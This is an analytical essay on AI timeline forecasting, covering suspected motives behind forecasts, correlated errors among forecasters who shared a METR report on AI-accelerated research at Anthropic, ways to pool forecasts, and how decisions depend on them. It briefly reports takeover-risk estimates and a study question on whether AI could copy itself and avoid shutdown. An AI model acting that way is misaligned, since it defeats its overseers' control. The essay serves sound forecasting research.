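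Valentine expects people to say in 2028 that timelines turned out a little longer than they thought, but that AGI is still just around the corner. A friend of Valentine's compared this pattern to a Shepard tone, a sound that loops but seems to rise forever. Telling people that fear may be shaping their view won't help, because they can truthfully answer that the danger is real and then conclude that fear has nothing to do with how they see it.

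The post also argues that decades of frightening people into action lead to burnout and to excuses for bad behavior. It therefore proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025, the community should pause and ask whether emotional distress is driving its focus on doom. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell a stock if it falls to a set price, because they may judge poorly once they are losing money.

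The strongest reply was that 2028 is too early. Oliver Habryka wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely in 2032–2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence about roughly 80% of registered predictions. Someone with a median of 2030–2032 could consistently still expect AGI within a few years when 2028 arrived. Valentine hadn't known this and conceded that a clear date for reconsidering was harder to find than assumed in the post.

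Another reader said outsiders get that impression because *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* reached far more people than forecasts with longer timelines did. Surprising predictions attract attention, which partly explains the difference. If 2028 is uneventful, that would discredit the process that made those forecasts famous, and people who became worried through that process should reconsider, even if most safety researchers needn't.

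Some replies questioned the mechanism. One reader claimed to be grimmer and more traumatized than most of the community, but had much longer timelines. This reader thought people wanted company and that worrying about short timelines together gave them a shared purpose. Another objected that the post came too close to "Bulverism", which means explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. Valentine answered that the date was meant to help find observations that could prove the idea wrong, and that the trauma story was only one example of how frightening predictions might spread whether or not they were true.

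One reader suggested a test that doesn't require waiting. The reader argued that timelines matter more to people emotionally than strategically, while research on how AI models work internally matters more strategically. If the community pays more attention to timelines than their strategic value justifies, that would support Valentine's view. The reader guessed that fear drives a majority of the people involved. The test is clever, but it needs an independent estimate of how much timelines matter for strategy, and people who disagree about fear will probably disagree about that too.

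A simpler check is the direction of a forecaster's errors. If fear keeps the deadline close, the forecast date should get about a year later every year. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from roughly three years away in April 2025 to nearly four in January 2026, which fits Valentine's pattern well. But by August 2026 it was only 15 months away. One forecaster over 16 months isn't enough to settle the question, but his deadline has come closer. Yudkowsky's forecasts from around 2000 fit the pattern better.

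Valentine never precisely defined "basically like it does today", but after AI's results in mathematics and coding since 2025, few people are likely to think January 2028 feels like June 2025. The pause would then never happen, and nobody would learn how much fear affects the forecasts, because a frightened person can still be right about the pace of progress.

Claims about hidden feelings are hard to test, partly because opposite behavior can seem to support them. Valentine infers a hidden motive from how desperate people sound, while Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, infers one from how calm they sound. Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers are sincere but thinks their clinical tone hides pleasure in imagining a glorious battle against machines. Neither writer says what tone a researcher without a hidden motive would use.

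### Are the warnings marketing?

A more cynical theory is that AI companies talk about catastrophe to sell their products. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions. In one, companies want customers to infer that AI that could kill everyone must also be good enough for office work. In another, talk of extinction distracts from current harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is that frightened governments will let only a few well-connected companies build AI.

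Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In the 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, became an activist without having worked for a major AI company. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

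Some people have also risked or given up money to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. If equity were the main reason for these warnings, the warnings should fade after people leave, but these two became more outspoken.

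Company leaders also held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. He had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so the shares he received in the 2020s can't have caused the beliefs he held at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety.

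This is a convincing answer to the claim that executives invented the danger to raise their share price, but it doesn't show that their current forecasts are unbiased. Someone who founded a company because they sincerely believed AI was dangerous can still find it easier to accept evidence that the company's technology is improving fast. Companies can also choose which of their sincere beliefs to publicize.

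Alexander's evidence is also about danger rather than dates. Academics in the 2024 survey shared the leaders' worry but expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve long-standing math problems. Their agreement that AI could be catastrophic doesn't support a leader's forecast that it will be extremely capable by 2027. Amodei's concern in 2013 doesn't support that date either, since people can worry about something for decades before it happens.

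Others accuse Amodei of playing the danger down. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview in September 2026 in which Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill everyone. He changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was calling the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". A company about to sell shares has reason both to impress investors and to reassure the public. The same financial motive could therefore lead it to overstate its capabilities and understate the danger, so a test should score statements about each separately.

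### Where evidence on motives is missing

The most directly studied motive is the wish to see advanced AI before dying, though AI Impacts thinks it has little effect. If people did predict that advanced AI would arrive just before their own likely death, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who both expected to live to 85 would give dates about 40 years apart.

The test works less well for today's short timelines. Both of those people could expect to be alive in 2030, so the same date would satisfy each one's wish to see AI. Also, AI Impacts last updated its assessment in 2020, before most of the recent forecasts.

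There seem to be no good measurements of the other motives. Studies could compare researchers' forecasts before and after they win grants that depend on short timelines, or ask people for one anonymous forecast and one under their own name. Anonymous timelines should be shorter if people lengthen their public ones to avoid ridicule, and longer if they shorten their public ones to impress colleagues. But if people believe their own biased forecasts, the two will be the same, and only their errors over many questions will show the bias.

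## How to weigh agreement among forecasters who share evidence

In the first half of November 2026, several well-known writers and researchers on AI risk announced that they expected superhuman AI sooner than they had before. They are well informed and have often disagreed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nearly all of them had just read the same report. If that report was misleading, most of them are probably wrong in the same direction, and asking more people who have read it won't help much.

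### Why twenty forecasts can count as fewer than two

Suppose *n* equally skilled people forecast when AI will reach some milestone. Each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. If the errors were independent, it would be σ² / *n*. Comparing the two shows how many independent people would be as informative as the group:

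effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula for correlated questions also applies to forecasters. If twenty people's errors correlate at 0.6, the effective number of independent forecasters is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding more people with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, so two people with independent errors would be more informative than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.6.

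If each person's error has a standard deviation of five years, the average of twenty independent forecasts has a standard deviation of 1.1 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, that figure rises to 3.9 years, only slightly better than asking one person. The forecasts would still look quite close together, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 years around their average, because the shared part of the error shifts them all in the same direction. Someone who calculated from that spread and assumed independence would estimate the average's standard error at 0.7 years, less than a fifth of the true figure.

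How much weight agreement deserves depends on the correlation between forecasters' errors, not between their forecasts. If the errors of twenty forecasters had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the twenty would count as about four independent forecasters. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI timelines, because nobody yet knows the errors. Twenty people who read the same accurate measurement will agree because it's accurate, but any one of them could have reported it just as well.

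### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted the November updates. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

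METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
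| The index under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first would weaken the case for a doubling.

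METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, which matches the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November revision.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to share its main conclusions and to describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check it. Even the full evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, since METR notes that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

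### How forecasters responded

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after the report came out, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. AI progress depends on computing power and better algorithms, and faster research improves only the algorithms. To double overall progress, algorithms might have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labor matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. The speed-up in labor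 also has to keep growing as the easier ideas run out, so Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

These steps magnify any error in METR's figure. Under Cotra's assumptions, if AI caused the whole acceleration, progress at 1.3 times the old rate would require an initial labor speed-up of only 2 to 2.6 times, while progress at 3 times the old rate would require one of 16 to 25 times. The staff's estimate gives the higher figures some support, but it comes from the company that METR was studying.

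Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research from the conclusion that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Davidson became much more confident of the first and moderately more confident of the second. A doubling without a serious shortage of computing power is evidence against the view of economists who expected such a shortage to prevent any large speed-up. A shortage could still become a problem later, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

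Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular AI podcast, changed his forecast more. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Three days later Paul Christiano told Patel in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if companies don't slow down. He also thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In 2022 he had given transformative AI only a 25% chance by 2040.

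### Should they have updated earlier?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, updated his views only slightly because he had already made major updates. He was surprised by how many other people were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Yet Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. Anyone who believed that estimate had much less reason to be shocked by METR's figure of about two.

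Outsiders had some reason to discount a company's estimate of its own progress. Suppose Anthropic had a 90% chance of reporting a large speed-up if there was one and a 60% chance if there wasn't. Its report would then favor a real speed-up by only 1.5 to 1. If METR's chances of reaching the same conclusion were 80% and 20%, its report would favor a real speed-up by 4 to 1. So people who updated more in November than in September could have been reasoning well.

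Anthropic seems to have understated the speed-up from AI in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

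Anthropic may have had a reason to stay below two, since its safety policy, as Cotra explains, defines "dramatically accelerated progress" partly as a doubling of the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A reader who automatically discounts company claims as hype would have adjusted Anthropic's figure in the wrong direction.

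So Mowshowitz is right that people could have updated substantially before November, but wrong that METR's report should have changed little. The report gave people outside Anthropic their first reason to believe the number without trusting Anthropic's public statements.

### How much of the agreement was independent

One way to judge independence is to imagine that METR had reported a speed-up of 1.3 and ask which forecasts would have changed. Cotra's argument would have been much weaker, and most of Davidson's updates would have disappeared. Patel's forecast would have lost one of its main supports but kept others. Mowshowitz's would have changed least, since he relied on what companies had already published.

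Even Mowshowitz's evidence overlaps with METR's, because Anthropic's public estimates and METR's assessment both come largely from Anthropic's internal data. A problem with Anthropic's benchmark index could therefore affect both. People outside METR who agree that AI caused most of the acceleration are mostly trusting METR, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. On that point, agreement from Cotra, Patel and Mowshowitz adds little to METR's own judgment.

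Patel's most independent evidence is AI's progress in mathematics, because outsiders can check the proofs and no redacted data are involved. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of math that AI does best, because researchers can test whether a change works without understanding why. A critic objected that defining what to measure is most of the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. That's a reasonable answer for training language models, but it's less clear that such measures exist for everything a human expert does.

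Nearly all these forecasts also assume that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work. METR's figure concerns well-specified tasks, and math proofs are about as well specified as a task can be. If progress on messier work is much slower, both would mislead people in the same direction.

Christiano's forecast is harder to assess. He recently joined OpenAI's board, although he gave the interview as a private citizen. His one-in-three estimate would add information that nobody could get from Anthropic if it draws on unpublished OpenAI data. If he relied mostly on the same public evidence as everyone else, it would add his judgment but few new facts.

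The forecasters also talk to each other. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Patel wrote parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and had spent months debating these questions. In September, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) had already argued that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI scene "amplifies any AI concern". Lambert recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when predicted. Culture can't explain why Anthropic's index rose faster, but it could explain why so many people drew similar conclusions from it.

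Patel is a partial exception because he had argued for a year and a half that poor learning abilities were holding models back. A skeptic's change of position is usually informative even if the skeptic has read the same report as everyone else, unlike another prediction of imminent superintelligence from someone who expects it whatever happens.

### Own-model forecasts and adjusted forecasts

Some overlap comes from deference, which means moving towards another person's forecast because of who holds it. An own-model forecast uses only the forecaster's own evidence and reasoning, while an adjusted forecast also takes account of what other people think. The adjusted forecast is usually better to act on, because other people know things the forecaster doesn't. But forecasts are harder to combine when people publish only their adjusted ones.

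Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028. One has a detailed model that gives 50%, and the other four would each say 10%. Those four respect their colleague, so they each move halfway toward 50% and publish 30%. A newcomer who averages the five published numbers gets 34%, but the average before the four adjusted their forecasts was 18%. The first researcher's model gets 60% of the weight in the newcomer's average, when it should get 20%.

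The newcomer may have been right to give that model more weight, but did so without choosing to. The first researcher could also be wrong to treat the colleagues' move to 30% as confirmation.

Something like this can happen in public debate. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano as one of the most respected safety researchers, whose words "carry considerable weight". Häggström had begun shortening his timelines a week earlier, and Christiano's interview led him to shorten them further. Deferring to Christiano seems reasonable, but a reader who then counts the two men as separate votes gives Christiano's judgment extra weight.

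Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both numbers and saying whose views changed the second one. For example, a researcher could write "15% on my own model, 30% after talking to colleagues at METR". It helps to write down the first number before asking anyone else, because people find it hard to remember what they would have thought on their own. Readers who combine forecasts should use the own-model numbers. Those numbers can still have correlated errors if everyone built their model on the same report, but deference no longer adds to the correlation.

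### Combining the numbers

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take the median. It worked well in the 2022 tournament, and one careless or extreme answer barely affects it. But it doesn't account for how confident each forecaster is, and with only two forecasts it is just their average.

Another method is to average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. For example, two forecasters might give probabilities of 5% and 25%.

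| | 5% forecast | 25% forecast | Average, equal weights | Average, 25% counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.94 | −1.10 | −2.02 | −1.56 |
| Probability | 5% | 25% | 12% | 17% |

Averaging the probabilities directly would give 15% and 20%. Averaging log-odds counts a change from 1% to 2% as large, which makes sense because the chance of the event doubles. But it also gives a lot of influence to anyone who reports a tiny probability. If two people say 25% and one says 0.01%, the log-odds average is about 2%, while the median is 25%. Researchers should probably use the median unless they have reason to think everyone chose their extreme numbers carefully.

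The effective number of forecasters can help set the weights. Suppose twenty colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 all forecast 25%, and one equally skilled outsider, whose errors are independent of theirs, forecasts 5%. Weighting all twenty-one people equally gives a combined forecast of 23%. Counting the colleagues as 1.6 people, their effective number, gives 14%.

Shared evidence also affects whether forecasts should be averaged. If two people both start at 10% and each sees evidence that triples the odds, each moves to 25%. The combined forecast should be 25% if they saw the same evidence, but if their evidence was independent, the odds should triple twice, from 1:9 to 1:1, which gives 50%. Averaging their forecasts would give 25% in both cases. When people agree for independent reasons, the combined forecast should therefore move further from their starting point than any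 individual forecast did. The November forecasters shared too much evidence to justify much of this extra movement.

Adding more forecasters can make a combined forecast worse. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus contest between professionals and AI systems, all 274 bots combined trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, but the top ten bots combined nearly matched them. The bots probably differed far more in skill than the experts and superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. Pooling helps most when forecasters are about equally skilled and make different mistakes.

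### Correcting for past errors

If a group's forecasts have usually been too early or too late, a researcher can correct its next one. For dates, it makes sense to scale the predicted wait. If past milestones took about 75% as long as the group predicted, a new forecast of 40 months becomes 30.

A full correction is only right when the past error is well established. Suppose a group's forecasts have been six months too late on average, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 12 months. Suppose also that the lasting biases of groups like this one are centered on zero, with a standard deviation of six months. The best correction is then this fraction of the average error:

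6² / (6² + 12² / *n*)

Here *n* is the effective number of past questions. With 20 independent questions, the fraction is 83%, so the researcher should move the date about five months earlier. But 20 questions whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as only 1.9 independent questions, so the fraction falls to 32% and the correction to about two months.

It is easiest to overcorrect a group's forecasts when the group has already noticed its mistake. For example, someone whose dates were too late because they ignored how much AI speeds up research may have read METR's report and added that effect. Moving their new date even earlier because their old ones were too late would correct the same mistake twice. After November, this is a serious risk for forecasts by people such as Patel and Christiano.

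Corrections for past errors can also overshoot when those errors were about a different subject. A group that underestimated benchmark scores may have been right about robots, chip plants or public opinion. It's even less clear how to correct the group's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, because the group may have misjudged the pace of progress but not the level that AI has to reach.

Broad impressions of whose forecasts were too slow are also unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that progress outpaced the forecasts of even those who expected it to be fast. That's true of many forecasts about 2026, particularly in math. But as late as July, the *AI 2027* forecasters judged that progress was slower than in their scenario. Moving every date earlier because everyone was supposedly too slow would make some of the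 most aggressive forecasts less accurate.

### A search for questions that would change people's minds

Talking to people outside the community is one way to find errors that its members share. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

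The skeptics and the participants concerned about AI risk spent eight weeks reading and debating. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate didn't cause all of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

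The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, though often debated, would do little to bring the groups together.

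A question can still matter to one side even if it doesn't close the gap. In the study's example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The participant would usually learn only a little, but occasionally a lot. The two groups also tended to care about different questions. The concerned group wanted to see results from alignment research, and the skeptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior.

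For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The study suggests that this is mostly because people expect their peers to respond to new information, and that social pressure is a less likely explanation. Either way, when members of such a group change their views together, part of the change may come from their reacting to one another.

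The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. This agreement deserves more weight than a similar agreement within either group, because the two groups relied on very different reasoning. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other species when humans arrived. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

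When two forecasts are this far apart, the combined number depends heavily on how they are averaged. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the log-odds average is 1.7%. A researcher who needs one number for the risk would have to defend the choice of method, and the study can't show which is better. For disagreements like this, it's probably more honest to keep both forecasts and ask what follows if each is right.

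### AI systems as outside forecasters

AI forecasters might seem to offer another outside view, since they have no careers in AI safety and own no shares. De Neufville thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 considered them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that was still running. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system but is fairly cautious, comparing tournament placings to exhibition results. Human professionals also took the top four individual places in the contest that Wilson describes.

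In half an hour, AI systems can do research that would take de Neufville a week. One read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. Like people, they can still be overconfident or misapply probability.

Forecasters have a worse record on AI itself than on other subjects. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. By late November it had solved two. One miss at 5% is weak evidence, but it follows several years of errors in the same direction. AI forecasters learn from human writing, and many use the same few language models, so their errors probably correlate with one another and with those of human superforecasters.

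AI systems have also had less testing on conditional questions, the kind researchers most need to answer. These ask what will happen if something else happens first, such as how much later human-level AI would arrive if companies slowed down. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute now tests the systems' grasp of cause and effect with a strategy game, in which it can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

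AI forecasters allow an experiment that is impossible with people, although good ones are too new for anyone to have tested their accuracy over ten years. A researcher could ask a system for a forecast using only evidence from before November 2026, then ask again after adding METR's report, and again after adding the reactions of Cotra, Patel and others. If the reactions changed the forecast without adding new facts or arguments, the system would be counting the same evidence twice. The size of each change would also show how much of the November update came from the report itself.

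### What an outsider should make of the community's claims

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) considers how an outsider should respond to the AI safety community. Many of its members now believe that AI will soon take over most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each belief is partly about the direction of change and partly about its speed and scale.

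Williams is broadly sympathetic to skeptics who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt all three claims. One reason is that extraordinary changes are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs very strong evidence. But Williams knows of no decisive argument against the community's view. Even the best objections suggest only that improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual. An outsider should therefore accept that the community may be right about the direction and take seriously that it may also be right about the speed.

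This distinction is useful, and Williams's article is a good argument. But it adds little independent support, because it relies on much of the same evidence as everyone else, including METR's assessment and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Being right about the direction is also little evidence about the date, as with the community's early bet that AI would matter.

People who accept the direction can still disagree substantially. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation held three weeks after METR's report, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance, and Ege Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. With equal weights, the log-odds average of these two probabilities is at least 33%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Both still thought the situation called for a serious plan.

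Erdil has known Kokotajlo's arguments since at least 2023, when they debated their timelines with Cotra. For an outsider estimating the speed of progress, Erdil's 20% forecast is probably more informative than another 50% forecast from someone who shares Kokotajlo's evidence and most of his assumptions.

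## How much a decision should depend on a forecast

A researcher who has heard Kokotajlo's forecast and Erdil's could spend months deciding whether the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is closer to 30% or 40%. This is worthwhile only if the answer would change what the researcher does, and often it wouldn't.

### A choice between three plans

Suppose a researcher can do urgent work on today's AI systems, slow work that takes years to produce results, or a mixture of the two. The table gives the value of each plan, on an arbitrary scale, if transformative AI comes soon and if it comes later. The last three columns give the average value for different chances that it comes soon.

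| Plan | AI comes soon | AI comes later | 20% chance of soon | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Slow | 1 | 8 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

If *p* is the chance that AI comes soon, urgent work is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. Slow work is worth 8 − 7*p*, and the mixed plan is worth 6 + *p*. The mixed plan therefore beats slow work when *p* is above 25% and urgent work when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%.

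Forecasters who say 30% and 55% should choose the same plan despite the gap of 25 percentage points, and so should forecasters who say 1% and 20%. Forecasters who say 20% and 30% should choose different plans, but either would lose only 0.4 by adopting the other's.

At Erdil's 20%, slow work is best, but the mixed plan is only 0.4 worse. At 50%, slightly below Kokotajlo's figure, the mixed plan is worth 6.5 and slow work only 4.5. Erdil would therefore give up much less by accepting the mixed plan than Kokotajlo would by accepting slow work, so they could agree on the mixed plan despite their different forecasts.

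The values in the table are also judgments, and changing them can affect which plan is best more than changing the forecast does. If urgent work were worth 20 when AI comes soon, it would be the best plan at any chance above 24%. If the mixed plan were worth only 5 in both cases, perhaps because switching between projects wastes time, it would never be best. The best plan would then change from slow to urgent work at 40%, so the disagreement between 30% and 55% would matter. If AI systems could finish research that humans had started, slow work might be worth 5 instead of 1 when AI comes soon, and it would then be the best plan at any chance below 50%.

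A researcher can use the same arithmetic to decide when to wait for more evidence. At 40%, the best plan is worth 6.4. A researcher who could find out for certain when AI was coming would average 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, so certainty is worth up to 2.4. But a report that could only move the forecast to 30% or 50% would be worth nothing, because the mixed plan would still be best.

### What mistakes cost in practice

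Real choices differ in how easily people can reverse them and in whether they can wait.

| Choice | Reversibility | Cost if AI comes later than forecast | Cost if AI comes sooner than forecast | Room to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career start | Leaving a degree is easier than returning to one | Missing skills and credentials | Still in training when the work matters most | Little |
| Research agenda | Switching takes months | Shallow work that dates quickly | Unfinished work | Some, during a pilot project |
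| Funder's spending rate | Savings remain available, but spent money is gone | No money left for later work | Money left unspent | A lot, reviewed each year |
| Public advocacy | People remember past claims | Lost credibility | An unprepared public | Some |
| Request for regulation | Laws are slow to pass and hard to repeal | Burdens without much benefit | Dangerous AI without safeguards | Little, if the law takes years |

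A student who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2032. If Kokotajlo is right about an intelligence explosion before 2029, it will happen in the student's first or second year. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is right, the student will have eight years to use the degree. A student who started the PhD and left after a year would lose a year, while skipping it could close off some jobs for much longer. The student should probably give a short-timelines forecast more weight when choosing a thesis topic than when deciding whether to enroll.

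*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, assumes that a wide range of timelines is plausible, including AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks before 2030. It concludes that leading AI developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, which they could put in place if timelines turned out to be short. This favors methods that already work on current systems and can improve later. It leaves room for slower research, but a company that relied only on that would have no safety methods ready in 2028.

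A funder can hedge more smoothly. Ignoring investment returns, a funder with $1 billion could spend $200 million a year for five years or $50 million a year for 20. If transformative AI arrives after five years, the slow spender will still have $750 million unspent. If it arrives after 20, the fast spender will have been out of money for 15 years. A funder who spends 10% of the remaining money each year will have spent 41% after five years and will still have 12% after 20. The funder can also change the rate as evidence arrives, although grantees may need a year or more to hire people.

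Advocacy can affect how soon advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that companies tried to meet. An advocate who warns that superintelligence is near may persuade some listeners to regulate it and others to invest in it.

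Regulating too late or too early can do serious harm. If regulation comes too late, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it comes too early, Sarma and colleagues argue, it can favor large companies over startups, restrict open-source development and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. The harms of early regulation are easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to measure. They also warn that almost any precaution can look worthwhile when compared with a possible catastrophe.

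Some proposals depend on forecasts much more than others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself with less and less human involvement), and pacing of the most advanced AI. The first three would be useful on most timelines. If self-improving AI were decades away, speed limits would have little benefit until then. The proposal also depends on whether Congress will act in time, and the safety community has a weak record of forecasting politics.

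Companies can make decisions that are easier to reverse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic can lift the pause whenever it wants, so a pause based on a mistaken forecast would harm the company less than a permanent ban would. For the same reason, the public can't rely on the pause as it could on a law.

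### The case against using risk estimates in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, though they accept that such estimates may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument doesn't cover forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

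In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the principle that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk of extinction, it has to explain the 10% to the people who lose out. They think a forecaster could try to justify such a number in three ways, and that all three fail.

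One way to make a forecast is to count similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. There is no comparable set of records for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

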